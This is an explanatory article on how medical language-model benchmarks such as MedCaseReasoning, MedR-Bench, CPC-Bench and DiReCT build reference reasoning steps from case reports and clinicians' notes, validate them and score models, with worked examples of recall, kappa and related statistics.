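# Scoring clinical reasoning against reference evidence: how the benchmarks are built and validated

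## What does it mean to score clinical reasoning against a reference?

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of questions or patient cases on which researchers test a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. Many well-known ones take their questions from licensing examinations and mark only the final answer. Some newer benchmarks also mark the explanation that the model writes. For that, their builders need something to compare the explanation with, and they take it from published case reports, patient notes, treatment guidelines, or clinicians who write out their own thinking for the purpose. The result is the reference reasoning: a set of reasoning steps against which a grader checks the model's text. A reasoning step is one separable statement, such as a finding that rules out a diagnosis. (Script concordance tests, a related format, use a panel's changing opinions about a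 diagnosis instead of written steps.)

A grader sees only the text of a response, so clinical reasoning has to be defined by what the text shows. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) uses the term "expressed clinical reasoning" for what a reader can observe in a response: how well it uses the information in the case, justifies its conclusions and proposes decisions. A score is therefore a judgement about one response to one case under one prompt. It is not direct evidence of general clinical competence or of benefit to patients, and it does not show whether the stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it produced the answer.

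A broader definition would need a consensus that medical education does not have. *Mapping clinical reasoning literature across the health professions* (Young, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 625 papers published between 1968 and 2014. Only 230 used the phrase "clinical reasoning", and the reviewers counted 110 other terms for it, from "critical thinking" to "diagnostic acumen". When six pairs of reviewers each checked whether seven papers belonged in the review, agreement within a pair ranged from 14% to 71%. The reviewers stopped work, and each wrote down a definition of clinical reasoning. These definitions varied, as *Drawing boundaries* (Young, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) describes.

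The same word can mean different things in different fields. Gordon, Rencic and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, found that surgeons used "judgment" to mean respect for tissue, which they measured by the force a trainee applied, while other fields used it to mean sound decisions about a patient. Gordon and colleagues do not think there is one correct definition, but they ask anyone who builds an assessment to state what it measures, and whether it treats reasoning as an outcome (did the trainee reach the right diagnosis?) or as a process (by what steps?). A benchmark with reference reasoning steps is meant to assess the process, or at least as much of it as is written down.

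### Why a correct diagnosis is not enough

The case for marking more than the diagnosis draws on results such as those in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, roughly as a consultation does. The model proposes a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the patient's symptoms), chooses tests, names a final diagnosis and plans treatment. Medical students marked the replies against the Manual's answer keys.

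The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the differential. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the work, reports that models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the pertinent information. On the differential, their failure rates were often above 80%, counting any answer that was not fully correct as a failure. A benchmark that scored only the final diagnosis would not have shown this weakness.

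The size of the gap is less certain. Full credit required choosing every correct option and no incorrect one, which is much harder with a list of diseases than with a single diagnosis. A model that named four of five expected diseases was not counted as fully correct, and neither was a model that named none. Rao and colleagues also left the models' optional reasoning settings off. They did not ask clinicians the same questions, so their results are not evidence that doctors would do better.

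Newer models still show the same ordering under a different marking scheme. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases that required them to request clinical information one item at a time. The models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis and 43.6% for differential reasoning. Differential reasoning was the weakest component for all 32, including Claude Opus 4.6, the best overall. Many of these models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the disabled settings in the earlier work are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

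### What IDEA and Revised-IDEA measure

Medical teachers faced a version of this problem before language models existed. They wanted to grade how trainees reason, and trainees already wrote admission notes, the notes a doctor makes on a newly admitted patient. Baker and colleagues built a tool called IDEA to grade such notes by medical students. Its full form also covers how well the student reports the history and examination, but its core is four elements whose initials give the tool its name:

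- an interpretive summary of the patient's problem
- a differential diagnosis that commits to the most likely disease
- an explanation of that choice
- the alternative diagnoses, with reasons

Raters score each element on a three-point scale. The original tool did not describe what a note must contain to earn each point.

Schaye, Miller and colleagues supplied those descriptions in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (2021). Their tool, Revised-IDEA, keeps the four elements and scores notes from 0 to 10. The summary earns up to four points, one each for key risk factors, the main complaint, the time course of the illness, and the use of abstract medical terms (for example, specifying one joint or several when the patient described a sore knee). The differential earns two points if the writer states and ranks it explicitly, and one if the list or the ranking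 is only implied. The explanations of the leading diagnosis and of the alternatives each earn one point for one piece of objective data and two for two or more. Schaye and colleagues set the threshold for high-quality documentation at 6, and 53% of 252 notes by residents and fellows (doctors in specialist training) reached it.

Both tools grade a writer's text, so they are natural and fairly direct precursors of benchmarks that grade a model's text. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, researchers at two American institutions developed automated assessments of residents' notes and compared them with clinicians' Revised-IDEA ratings.

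The panel that developed Revised-IDEA did not have the patients' full charts, so it rated whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. Used this way, the scale could give full marks to a tidy, well-ranked argument for the wrong disease. This matters a good deal for language models, which are very good at producing tidy arguments. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview earned a perfect score in 78 of 80 instances, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians and 16 of 80 for residents. When nearly every response gets the top mark, the scale cannot distinguish a good model from a better one.

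Braitsch and colleagues had the same difficulty with an adapted version. They applied it to 1,008 pieces of reasoning from 17 models, and 91% reached the threshold of 6, although their full set of 32 models averaged only 56% on the cases. Reasoning scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.56 across the 17 models, but one open model, GPT-OSS 120B, averaged 8.90 out of 10 for reasoning with an accuracy of 56.4%.

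Revised-IDEA checks whether a note gives two objective pieces of data to support its leading diagnosis. A reference is meant to add the particular findings that matter in that patient and what follows from each.

### One case, from source to score

In an invented example, a published report describes a 58-year-old woman who becomes breathless ten days after a knee replacement. Breathing in hurts, her left calf is swollen, her blood oxygen is low and her temperature is normal. The chest X-ray is clear, and repeated tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, are normal. A CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a clot in an artery of the lung.

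In the discussion, her doctors explain how they got there, and an extractor (a person or a language model) turns their account into five reference steps:

1. Recent knee surgery raises the risk of a clot.
2. The swollen calf suggests a clot in a leg vein.
3. The clear X-ray makes pneumonia and a collapsed lung unlikely.
4. The normal troponin counts against a heart attack.
5. The CT scan confirms a pulmonary embolism.

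The model under test receives the facts of the case without the discussion. It answers "pulmonary embolism", which is correct, and gives six reasons. A grader compares each reason with the reference.

| The model's reasoning step | In the reference? | Medically correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Knee surgery ten days ago raises the risk of a clot | Yes (step 1) | Yes |
| The swollen calf suggests a clot in a leg vein | Yes (step 2) | Yes |
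| The CT scan shows a clot in a lung artery | Yes (step 5) | Yes |
| Low oxygen with a clear X-ray fits a blocked artery better than diseased lung tissue | No | Yes |
| Pain on breathing in fits a clot that irritates the lining of the lung | No | Yes |
| The normal temperature rules out pneumonia | No | No |

The model's text contains three of the five reference steps, so its reasoning recall is 60%. MedR-Bench, a benchmark built from case reports, calls this measure completeness. Five of the model's six steps are medically correct, so its factuality is 83%. A benchmark that scored only the diagnosis would have given it 100%. The model left out the two steps in which the doctors ruled out other diseases, and its own reason for ruling out pneumonia is wrong, since a patient can have pneumonia without a fever.

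Each stage of this procedure can put an error into the 60%.

Extraction comes first. The doctors wrote that the X-ray made pneumonia "unlikely". If the extractor writes "excluded", or adds a blood test that the report never mentions, the reference is no longer faithful to the source, and a model can lose marks for failing to repeat something false. The way the extractor divides the reasoning into steps also affects the score. Splitting step 3 into one step for pneumonia and another for the collapsed lung lowers the model's recall to three in six, or 50%, even though its answer is the same.

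The reference can also be incomplete. The fourth and fifth rows of the table are good reasoning, but the model gets no credit for them in its recall because these particular doctors did not write them down. Some gaps of this kind are to be expected. According to the research behind *Collaborative Development of Feedback Concept Maps for Virtual Patient–Based Clinical Reasoning Education*, experienced clinicians in one discipline can reach the same diagnosis in the same case by different routes. Jiang and colleagues therefore want valid alternative routes to earn credit when they cover the same decisions.

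The annotators, the clinicians who write or check the reference, also make errors and disagree with each other. One may regard the troponin step as essential and another as routine. Benchmark builders usually settle such differences by adjudication, in which another clinician decides, but a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise. The same concept-map article cites an experiment in which experts' solutions to a case changed depending on whether they answered as examinees or as members of a panel.

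The last component is the grader, which in most large benchmarks is itself a language model. The fourth row is hard to grade. The model being tested uses the clear X-ray as evidence against diseased lung tissue, which is close to the point about pneumonia in reference step 3, but it doesn't mention pneumonia or a collapsed lung there. A lenient grader would accept the match, raising recall from 60% to 80%.

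### The statistics of matching and agreement

In the example, recall is the share of reference steps that the model produced (three of five), and precision is the share of the model's steps that match the reference (three of six, or 50%). Precision is harsher than factuality because it penalizes the model for sound steps that the reference lacks. The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.55 here.

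Researchers also use these measures to check a grader against clinicians, and macro-F1 is often the better choice for this. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, such as "present" and "absent", so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If clinicians judge 95 of 100 steps present and a grader marks all 100 present, the grader is right 95% of the time. Its F1 is 0.97 for "present" but 0 for "absent", so its macro-F1 is only 0.49.

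Rank correlation measures how closely two measures agree on the order of things. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.8. Because it uses only order, it ignores how far apart the scores are. For example, Rao and colleagues combined each model's results at the different stages into one score, the area of a five-cornered chart, and argued that it reveals differences that plain accuracy hides. The rank correlation between this score and accuracy was 0.98, so they order the models almost identically. The new score does spread the models out more, from 0.64 for the lowest to 0.78 for the highest, but much of that spread arises because area grows with the square of the radius. A model with 0.80 on every axis gets 0.64, and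 one with 0.88 gets 0.77.

Neither kind of measure tests whether two raters would give the same note the same mark. For marks on a scale, such as Revised-IDEA's 0 to 10, researchers use the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the notes rather than from differences between raters and random error. A value near 1 means it hardly matters who did the rating, and a value near 0 means the score carries almost no information about the note. Schaye and colleagues report 0.84 for three raters.

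For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a step is present, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa. Two raters who ticked boxes at random would still agree some of the time, and kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

As *Beyond kappa* explains, expected agreement is the product of the two raters' shares of "present" plus the product of their shares of "absent". If two clinicians each mark 95 of 100 reasoning steps present and agree on 92, expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), about 0.16. If each had marked 50 steps present and 50 absent, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

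| Each rater's split | Both "present" | Only one "present" | Both "absent" | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 present, 5 absent | 91 | 8 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.905 | 0.16 |
| 50 present, 50 absent | 46 | 8 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

In the first row, the same 92% agreement comes almost wholly from steps that nearly any rater would have marked present. Of the nine steps that either clinician marked absent, both marked only one absent. Their 92% agreement is therefore close to useless if the purpose is to find what a model left out.

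Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to cases where one outcome is very common or a rater strongly favours one label. Kappa can turn negative while raw agreement stays high, as in one of the worked tables in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. So a low kappa does not prove that the raters were careless. The two clinicians in the example each marked "absent" only five times, so they had little opportunity to show that they could agree about omissions.

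The difference between raw agreement and kappa matters because some benchmark builders report only raw agreement. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites an audit of 21 language models working as graders, across roughly half a million judgements, in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. Readers need to know how the labels were split before they can interpret a figure such as "92% agreement" in a benchmark paper.

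## How is reference reasoning extracted from published case reports?

A case report is a journal article about one patient, usually one with a rare or puzzling disease. Its discussion section often explains why the doctors settled on one diagnosis and rejected others. Case reports are therefore a natural source of reference reasoning, since clinicians have already written out the argument and anyone can read it. PubMed Central, the free archive of the US National Library of Medicine, holds about a hundred thousand open-access case reports.

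However, the reasoning is written in ordinary prose, mixed with literature reviews and accounts of surgery. Three benchmarks, MedCaseReasoning, MedR-Bench and CPC-Bench, used language models for most of the extraction. They differ in how much they let the model decide and in how they checked its output.

### From 98,994 reports to 897 test cases

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the longest filtering process, in *MedCaseReasoning*. They began with 98,994 open-access case reports from January 2005 to April 2025 and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", as a sign that the report discusses a differential diagnosis. This search is crude because it drops reports that weigh several diseases without using the word and keeps reports that mention only a differential white blood cell count.

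OpenAI's o4-mini, a fairly cheap reasoning model, then did two jobs on each report. One was to rewrite it as a teaching case with a patient presentation, a numbered list of reasons, and a diagnosis. Wu and colleagues instructed the model to list every alternative diagnosis in the article, with any reasons the article gave for considering and excluding it. Each entry had to be a short summary followed by a direct quotation. They also told the model not to add facts, even to fill a gap. The quotations are probably the best safeguard in the procedure, because a reader can search the article for them.

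The other job was to score the original report on five criteria that clinicians had developed:

- how thoroughly it presents the case (1 to 5)
- whether it discusses at least two plausible alternative diagnoses (yes or no)
- how far the diagnosis depends on combining several findings (1 to 5)
- how openly it lays out the reasoning (1 to 5)
- whether it states a final diagnosis (yes or no)

The scales come with descriptions of what the scores mean. For combining findings, a 1 means that a single clue is enough to reach the answer, and a 4 means that the reader has to combine three or more. Wu and colleagues removed reports that scored 1 or 2 for thoroughness, had fewer than two alternatives, or didn't state a diagnosis, which left 19,428.

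The next check used a model from a different company, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a model may miss its own mistakes. Gemini compared each teaching case with the source article and flagged invented details, altered quotations, a diagnosis revealed too early, or too little information to reach one. A single flag was enough to remove a case, and 14,489 cases remained.

| Stage | Decided by | Cases left | Share kept |
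|---|---|---|---|
| Open-access case reports | Article type | 98,994 | |
| Contains "differential" | Word search | 28,313 | 29% |
| Passes the criteria | o4-mini | 19,428 | 69% |
| No flags against the source | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14,489 | 75% |
| Test set | o4-mini's scores | 897 | 6% |

Gemini flagged 4,939 drafts, a quarter of those it checked, even though the model that wrote them had been instructed not to invent anything. The flags covered leaked diagnoses and missing test results as well as invented details, and some may have been false alarms, so the figure is not a fabrication rate. Still, it is high enough to be a reason not to rely on a single extraction pass without a second check.

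The 897 test cases come from reports that scored at least 4 for both combining findings and openness. Nearly all the other cases, 13,092, form a training set. Clinicians wrote the criteria, but language models applied them, and o4-mini's scores determined which reports could enter the test set. Physicians checked only a sample of the finished dataset, because Wu and colleagues considered expert verification of every step too expensive.

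### Where the patient's story has to stop

A case report normally states the diagnosis, often in its title, so the model under test is shown the patient's story only up to an information cutoff. The cutoff has to be late enough that the diagnosis can be made, but early enough to leave out findings that reveal it, such as a biopsy result.

Wu and colleagues had o4-mini choose this point before it wrote the case. The model first noted what made the case difficult and which details would give away the diagnosis. It was then supposed to include only what the doctors knew before they formed a working differential: the complaint, the history, the examination and the early tests. The reference reasons were also supposed to use only information from before the cutoff. In the pulmonary embolism example, the cutoff would fall before the CT scan, so the fifth reference step ("The CT scan confirms a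 pulmonary embolism") would have to be removed, but the steps about the X-ray and the troponin could stay.

One of their published examples follows this pattern fairly well. A patient with Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body, develops psychosis after a liver transplant. The reference diagnosis is schizophrenia, supported by three reasons that each rule out another explanation. A return of Wilson disease is unlikely because copper metabolism is normal and there is no abnormal accumulation. The anti-rejection drug tacrolimus is unlikely to be the cause because its level had not risen before the psychosis began, and the psychosis continued after the level fell. There is also no sign of drug use or another medical cause. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered "post-liver-transplant psychosis" and gave only one of the three reasons.

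Another of their examples is flawed because both reference reasons rely on findings that are missing from the case presentation. A 47-year-old woman has suspicious calcifications on a mammogram. A needle biopsy shows ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the milk ducts, and the presentation ends with her decision to have the breast removed. The expected diagnosis is sebaceous carcinoma, a rare tumour whose cells resemble those of oil glands. The reference reasons are that, under the microscope, the tumour cells have features of oil glands and lack the glycogen found in a similar-looking cancer.

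A model could reach that diagnosis only by guessing, and it has no evidence from which to derive the two reasons. The case breaks the rule that reasons must rest on information already given, yet it passed Gemini's check and the paper presents it as an example. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some impossible and some trivial cases remain in the data.

### What the physicians' approval rates measure

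Four board-certified American physicians reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases to estimate how often the extraction goes wrong. They spent 10 to 20 minutes on each case and responded to three statements.

| Statement about the case | Physicians agreed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The presentation and reasoning contain no invented details | 98% | 95–100% |
| The diagnosis is true to the article and can reasonably be inferred from the presentation | 92% | 86–97% |
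| The reasoning steps are true to the article and clinically relevant | 93% | 88–98% |

These are good results. If the test set has the same error rate as the sample, about 63 of its 897 cases (the interval is about 18 to 108) contain reasoning that a physician would reject as unfaithful to the source or irrelevant. About another 72 have a diagnosis that is wrong or cannot be reached. The true numbers may be lower, since the test set over-represents reports with unusually clear reasoning.

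The percentages in Wu and colleagues' "Physician Agreement" column show how often physicians agreed with the statement. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have produced 100%. The percentages do not measure whether two physicians would have given the same verdict on the same case.

*DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, did measure agreement between raters. It used GPT-4.1 mini to extract clinical events, such as a scan or a blood test, from 510 case reports in PubMed Central. Two annotators independently compared 52 of the events with the original articles. They gave the same label to 48 (92.3%), and Cohen's kappa was 0.874, which is high.

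One annotator judged that the articles supported all 52 events, and the other accepted 50. Although they agreed on 50 events, kappa for those yes-or-no verdicts alone would be exactly zero, an extreme case of the kappa paradox. The high kappa must come from finer distinctions in the labels. Even here, approval rates alone would have been uninformative, so having two physicians answer each of the MedCaseReasoning questions would not have helped much by itself. A graded scale would be more revealing, as would a few cases with planted errors.

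Wang and colleagues also had the annotators read two cases from beginning to end, and both annotators found discrepancies in the order of events in each case. A cutoff depends on that order, so a presentation can be faulty even when every fact in it is accurate.

The three statements don't address whether the list of reasons is complete. If an article gives five reasons and the extractor finds only one, the case can still pass all three. *EviDx* (2026), a paper on AI agents that gather evidence for a diagnosis, did check for omissions. Three physicians reviewed 100 cases in which a language model had marked the important evidence. A majority of them found nothing missing in 83 cases, minor gaps in 13 and major gaps in none. They reached no majority on the other four.

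That is encouraging, but the task was easier. The model in *EviDx* had to copy passages exactly, and the researchers checked that each one appeared in the case text. MedCaseReasoning's extractor had to identify an argument, summarise it and support it with a quotation, which it could shorten. Gemini's instructions also allowed paraphrased quotations if they kept the meaning, so a simple text search would not confirm all of them.

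### MedR-Bench summarises the discussion section

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, used the same archive but excluded reports published before July 2024 to avoid cases that the models had seen in training. This left 3,817 reports. They used GPT-4o to discard those unrelated to diagnosis or treatment and restructure the rest. The resulting benchmark, MedR-Bench, has 957 diagnosis cases and 496 treatment cases. Close to half of these cases, 656, involve a rare disease.

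Each case has a patient summary, a reasoning process and a result. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning process by summarising the article's discussion section. For a diagnosis, it covers the differential and explains the final choice. For a treatment, which MedCaseReasoning does not cover, it gives the goals and the reasons for the chosen plan. The reasoning process is continuous text, and GPT-4o divides it into steps only when scoring a model's answer. GPT-4o therefore processes the clinicians' reasoning twice before it is compared with the answer, and how it splits the text affects reasoning recall, as in the embolism example.

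In MedR-Bench, Qiu and colleagues gave the model either the whole summary, including every test result, or a version without the test results, rather than choosing a cutoff for each patient's story. With the second version, the model had to request the results from another language model playing the patient.

They offer weaker evidence that the extracted reasoning is faithful to the source. The human checks they describe concern the grader's decisions, and they list possible errors in the automatic conversion as a limitation. However, they released all the cases and invited clinicians to review them. The figures here come from the March 2025 preprint. *Nature Communications* published the article later that year without "Real-world" in the title.

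### CPC-Bench starts from a physician's argument

The third benchmark draws on the clinicopathologic conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. In each, an expert works through a difficult case in front of colleagues. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) collected all 7,102 conferences up to February 2025 and built ten tasks from them, with a total of 47,648 questions.

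Only one of the ten tasks scores reasoning against a reference, and it uses 377 conferences from 2015 onwards. Each reference step has an unusually strict format, consisting of a diagnosis, a piece of evidence, and a label for whether the evidence supports the diagnosis or counts against it. In the embolism example, one step would be "heart attack, normal troponin, against". A model's step has to match all three parts. The meaning of a step in this format is less open to dispute than that of a summary sentence, but the format cannot easily express a point that depends on several findings together.

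The conferences are easier to use than ordinary case reports because the journal prints the "Presentation of Case" and the expert's "Differential Diagnosis" as separate sections, followed by the later tests and the answer. Benchmark developers therefore don't have to choose where to cut off the case. However, the conferences come from one hospital, whereas the cases in MedCaseReasoning come from 813 journals.

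Ten physicians, five of them residents, annotated 100 conferences. Each physician annotated 20, and each conference went to two physicians so that Buckley and colleagues could compare their annotations. The physicians marked the separate events in the patient's history, the type of each event, and whether each test result was abnormal or explicitly normal. The researchers used these annotations to develop and validate a procedure in which o3-mini, another OpenAI model, annotated the remaining conferences.

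Buckley and colleagues call the whole benchmark "physician-validated", which is a fair description of the case timelines but less clearly fair for the reference reasoning. The annotations they describe cover what happened to the patient and when, while the steps in the reasoning task come from the expert's argument about what those events meant. Agreement on the date of a scan is not evidence that anyone correctly extracted the reason the scan makes lymphoma unlikely.

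| | MedCaseReasoning | MedR-Bench | CPC-Bench, reasoning task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Case reports, 2005–2025 | Case reports from July 2024 | Hospital conferences, 2015–2025 |
| Cases | 14,489, of which 897 for testing | 1,453 | 377 |
| Form of a reference step | Summary with quotation | Part of a summary | Diagnosis, evidence, for or against |
| Cutoff | Chosen by o4-mini | With or without test results | Printed section break |
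| Human check | Approval rates for 100 cases | None described for the references | Double annotation of events |

### What the models scored

On MedCaseReasoning in 2025, OpenAI's o3 gave the correct diagnosis in 47.0% of cases on a single attempt, and in 64.5% when at least one of ten attempts had to be correct. DeepSeek-R1, the best open model in the comparison, reached 32.0% and 48.0%. Its reasoning contained 64.2% of the reference steps, the highest reasoning recall that Wu and colleagues measured. They could not measure o3's recall because OpenAI does not release the model's full reasoning.

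The missing steps were often diagnoses that a model had not considered, or findings that rule out a common disease. One model diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, in a patient with adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness that can look much like it. The patient's doctors had ruled out the infection because the rash was salmon-coloured and worsened when the fever spiked, but the model's reasoning did not include these findings.

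DeepSeek-R1 did far better on MedR-Bench. It diagnosed 89.8% of cases correctly when given all the test results, and 71.8% when it could request tests only once. An early reasoning version of Gemini had the highest reasoning recall in diagnosis, at 83.3%. Treatment was much harder, and no model's plans matched the reference more than 31% of the time.

The same model thus scored 32% on one set of cases and 90% on another from the same archive. Different graders and a different choice of reports may explain part of the gap, but the cutoff probably explains much more. MedCaseReasoning ends the case description before the decisive tests, while the easiest version of MedR-Bench includes every result in the report. An accuracy figure from either benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the case description ends.

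On the text tasks of CPC-Bench, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 76%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71%. CaBot, a system that Buckley and colleagues built from o3 and a search tool for medical literature, scored 81%. These averages mainly measure skills other than reasoning, because they pool questions across tasks and the multiple-choice task has 1,869 questions, compared with 377 cases for reasoning.

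*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for MedCaseReasoning, with a diagnostic accuracy of 55.0% for GPT-5.0 and 52.5% for DeepSeek-V4. GPT-5.0's explanations contained 50.8% of the reference steps, a smaller share than DeepSeek-R1's a year earlier. This does not show that reasoning got worse, because the 2025 figure came from DeepSeek-R1's full working, usually from an attempt that had reached the right diagnosis if there was one. Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning tended to contain a larger share of the reference steps. GPT-5.0's full working is not public.

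Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested models up to GPT-5.2 and found MedCaseReasoning among the hardest of their open-ended datasets. Each of the three teams used a different automated grader for the diagnoses, so the results cannot be compared directly as a trend. They also predate the strongest models of late 2026 and do not indicate what those models would score.

### Is a model-extracted reference still the clinicians' reasoning?

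*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) objects that existing datasets, including MedCaseReasoning and MedR-Bench, use rationales generated by language models as reference answers, and that these rationales may contain incorrect knowledge or flawed reasoning. For the paper's own benchmark, MedThink-Bench, medical experts wrote the reference reasoning.

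The references in MedCaseReasoning and MedR-Bench are "generated" in the sense that a language model extracts them from explanations doctors have published. Anyone with the article can check the result, whereas only an expert could detect a plausible mistake in an explanation the model produced from its own knowledge. For MedCaseReasoning, physicians found no invented details in 98% of cases and accepted the reasoning in 93%, which is evidence against the claim that its references are mostly a language model's own ideas about medicine.

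A weaker form of the objection still holds. The 98% figure covers only the cases that remained after Gemini had rejected a quarter of the drafts, so it supports the whole procedure, not extraction by a model alone. MedR-Bench relies on GPT-4o's summaries and has no comparable figure, so we can't assume that MedCaseReasoning's good result applies to it. An approval rate can also miss problems like the one in the sebaceous carcinoma case, where both reasons are backed by genuine quotations from the article but are useless as a test of reasoning from the presentation.

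MedCaseReasoning is also somewhat circular, because o4-mini selected the reports, wrote the references and later judged whether a model's reasoning matched them. If o4-mini tends to overlook a certain kind of argument, that argument may be missing from the references, and the scoring would not reveal the gap. Random extraction errors matter less when comparing models, because they lower every model's score by roughly the same amount. They matter more when someone reads the 64.2% literally and concludes that the model left out a third of what the doctors thought.

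A grader can sometimes score an answer correctly even when the reference is wrong. Warner and colleagues noticed that some of the newer models they used as graders had enough medical knowledge to correct poor reference answers. They regard this as both a benefit and a problem. When a grader overrides the reference, its score no longer measures agreement with clinicians.

A more direct test would have clinicians extract the reasons from a few dozen reports without seeing the model's version, then compare the two lists. Approval rates cannot replace this test, which would show the reasons the model missed as well as those it invented, and would avoid the risk that reviewers accept a draft too easily because it is fluent. Zhou and colleagues avoided extraction by having two physicians annotate each question independently, with a third to settle disagreements. They say the labour involved kept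 their dataset to 500 questions.

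## How do clinicians write reference reasoning for patient notes and exam questions?

When clinicians write the reference reasoning themselves, it doesn't have to be extracted from an article, but the benchmark's builders must decide what form it should take. Annotators can record only the reasoning that fits this form. For DiReCT, physicians linked lines of a hospital note to a chart based on diagnostic guidelines. For MedThink-Bench, medical experts listed the steps that lead to the answer of an exam question. For ASCENT, physicians wrote a provisional diagnosis at each stage of a case.

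### DiReCT links each observation to a guideline

*DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses 511 notes from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care patients' records. The team chose only notes with a single discharge diagnosis, covering 25 disease categories in five specialties. They kept six parts of each note, such as the main complaint, the physical examination and the test results, and removed any text that gave away the discharge diagnosis. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who built DiagTrace.)

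Eight specialists built a diagnostic graph for each disease category from published guidelines, which they supplemented from their own experience. Each graph links findings to the diagnoses they support, and tentative diagnoses to more definite ones. The first two columns below come from the heart failure graph, and the last two show how a physician might annotate an invented note.

| Diagnosis in the graph | What supports it | Line in the note | Physician's reason |
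|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected heart failure | Risk factors, symptoms or signs | Ankles swollen for two weeks | Ankle swelling is a typical symptom |
| Strongly suspected heart failure | BNP, a hormone from the strained heart, above 35 pg/mL | BNP 900 pg/mL | The level is far above the threshold |
| Heart failure | Abnormal ultrasound of the heart | Enlarged left atrium | This is one of the listed abnormalities |
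| Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction | Left ventricle ejects less than 40% of its blood per beat | Ejection fraction 30% | The value is below 40% |

Nine physicians annotated the real notes. They started from the known discharge diagnosis and followed the graph's path to it. For each supporting link, they marked an observation in the note and wrote down why it counted. Each observation could support only one diagnosis in the graph. Three senior medical experts then checked the annotations for accuracy and completeness. The average note has 8.5 observations, which makes about 4,300 written reasons in all. Because the experts reviewed finished annotations, their check does not show whether two physicians working separately would have marked the same observations.

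Wang and colleagues score a model on its diagnosis, its observations and its explanations. If the reference for a note has 8 observations and a model finds 10, of which 5 are the same, precision is 5/10 and recall is 5/8. "Completeness" is the number of shared observations divided by the number of different observations in the two lists together, here 5/13, or 38%. This is stricter than MedR-Bench's completeness, which is plain recall. An explanation matches when the model links a shared observation to the same diagnosis as the physician did and gives an equivalent reason. If 3 of the 5 match, the explanation score is 60% when divided by the shared observations and 23% when divided by all 13. The paper calls these scores "faithfulness", but they measure agreement with the physicians and cannot show whether the stated reasons produced the model's answer.

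In one real note from the dataset, the links show where a model's reasoning went wrong. The patient had a hemorrhagic stroke, a bleed in the brain. The note mentions amaurosis fugax, a brief loss of sight in one eye, which in the reference supports only "suspected stroke". It also mentions a hematoma, a pool of blood, in the thalamus, which is the key evidence for hemorrhagic stroke. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, treated the loss of sight as evidence for an ischemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery. That inference had some basis, since a briefly blocked artery is the usual cause of such sight loss, but the model gave the hematoma little weight by comparison and got the diagnosis wrong.

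### The graph raises the explanation score more than the diagnosis score

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between different inputs is still informative. These are the figures for GPT-4 Turbo:

| What the model received besides the note | Correct diagnosis | Completeness of observations | Matching explanations, of shared observations | Matching explanations, of all observations |
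|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the possible final diagnoses | 63.6% | 37.8% | 18.6% | 7.4% |
| The paths from tentative to final diagnoses | 61.0% | 39.1% | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| The paths and the supporting findings | 61.1% | 37.1% | 64.5% | 27.3% |

The model diagnosed about as well with the bare list as with the full graph, and it found about the same observations, but its explanation score over all observations was nearly four times as high with the full graph. Part of this gap comes from the metric, since a model that hasn't been given the graph is unlikely to use "strongly suspected heart failure" as a stage. The prompts also differed, and Wang and colleagues describe the comparison between these settings as rough. Still, much of the score measures whether the model uses the graph's categories, so 7.4% should not be read as the share of the model's reasoning that was sound.

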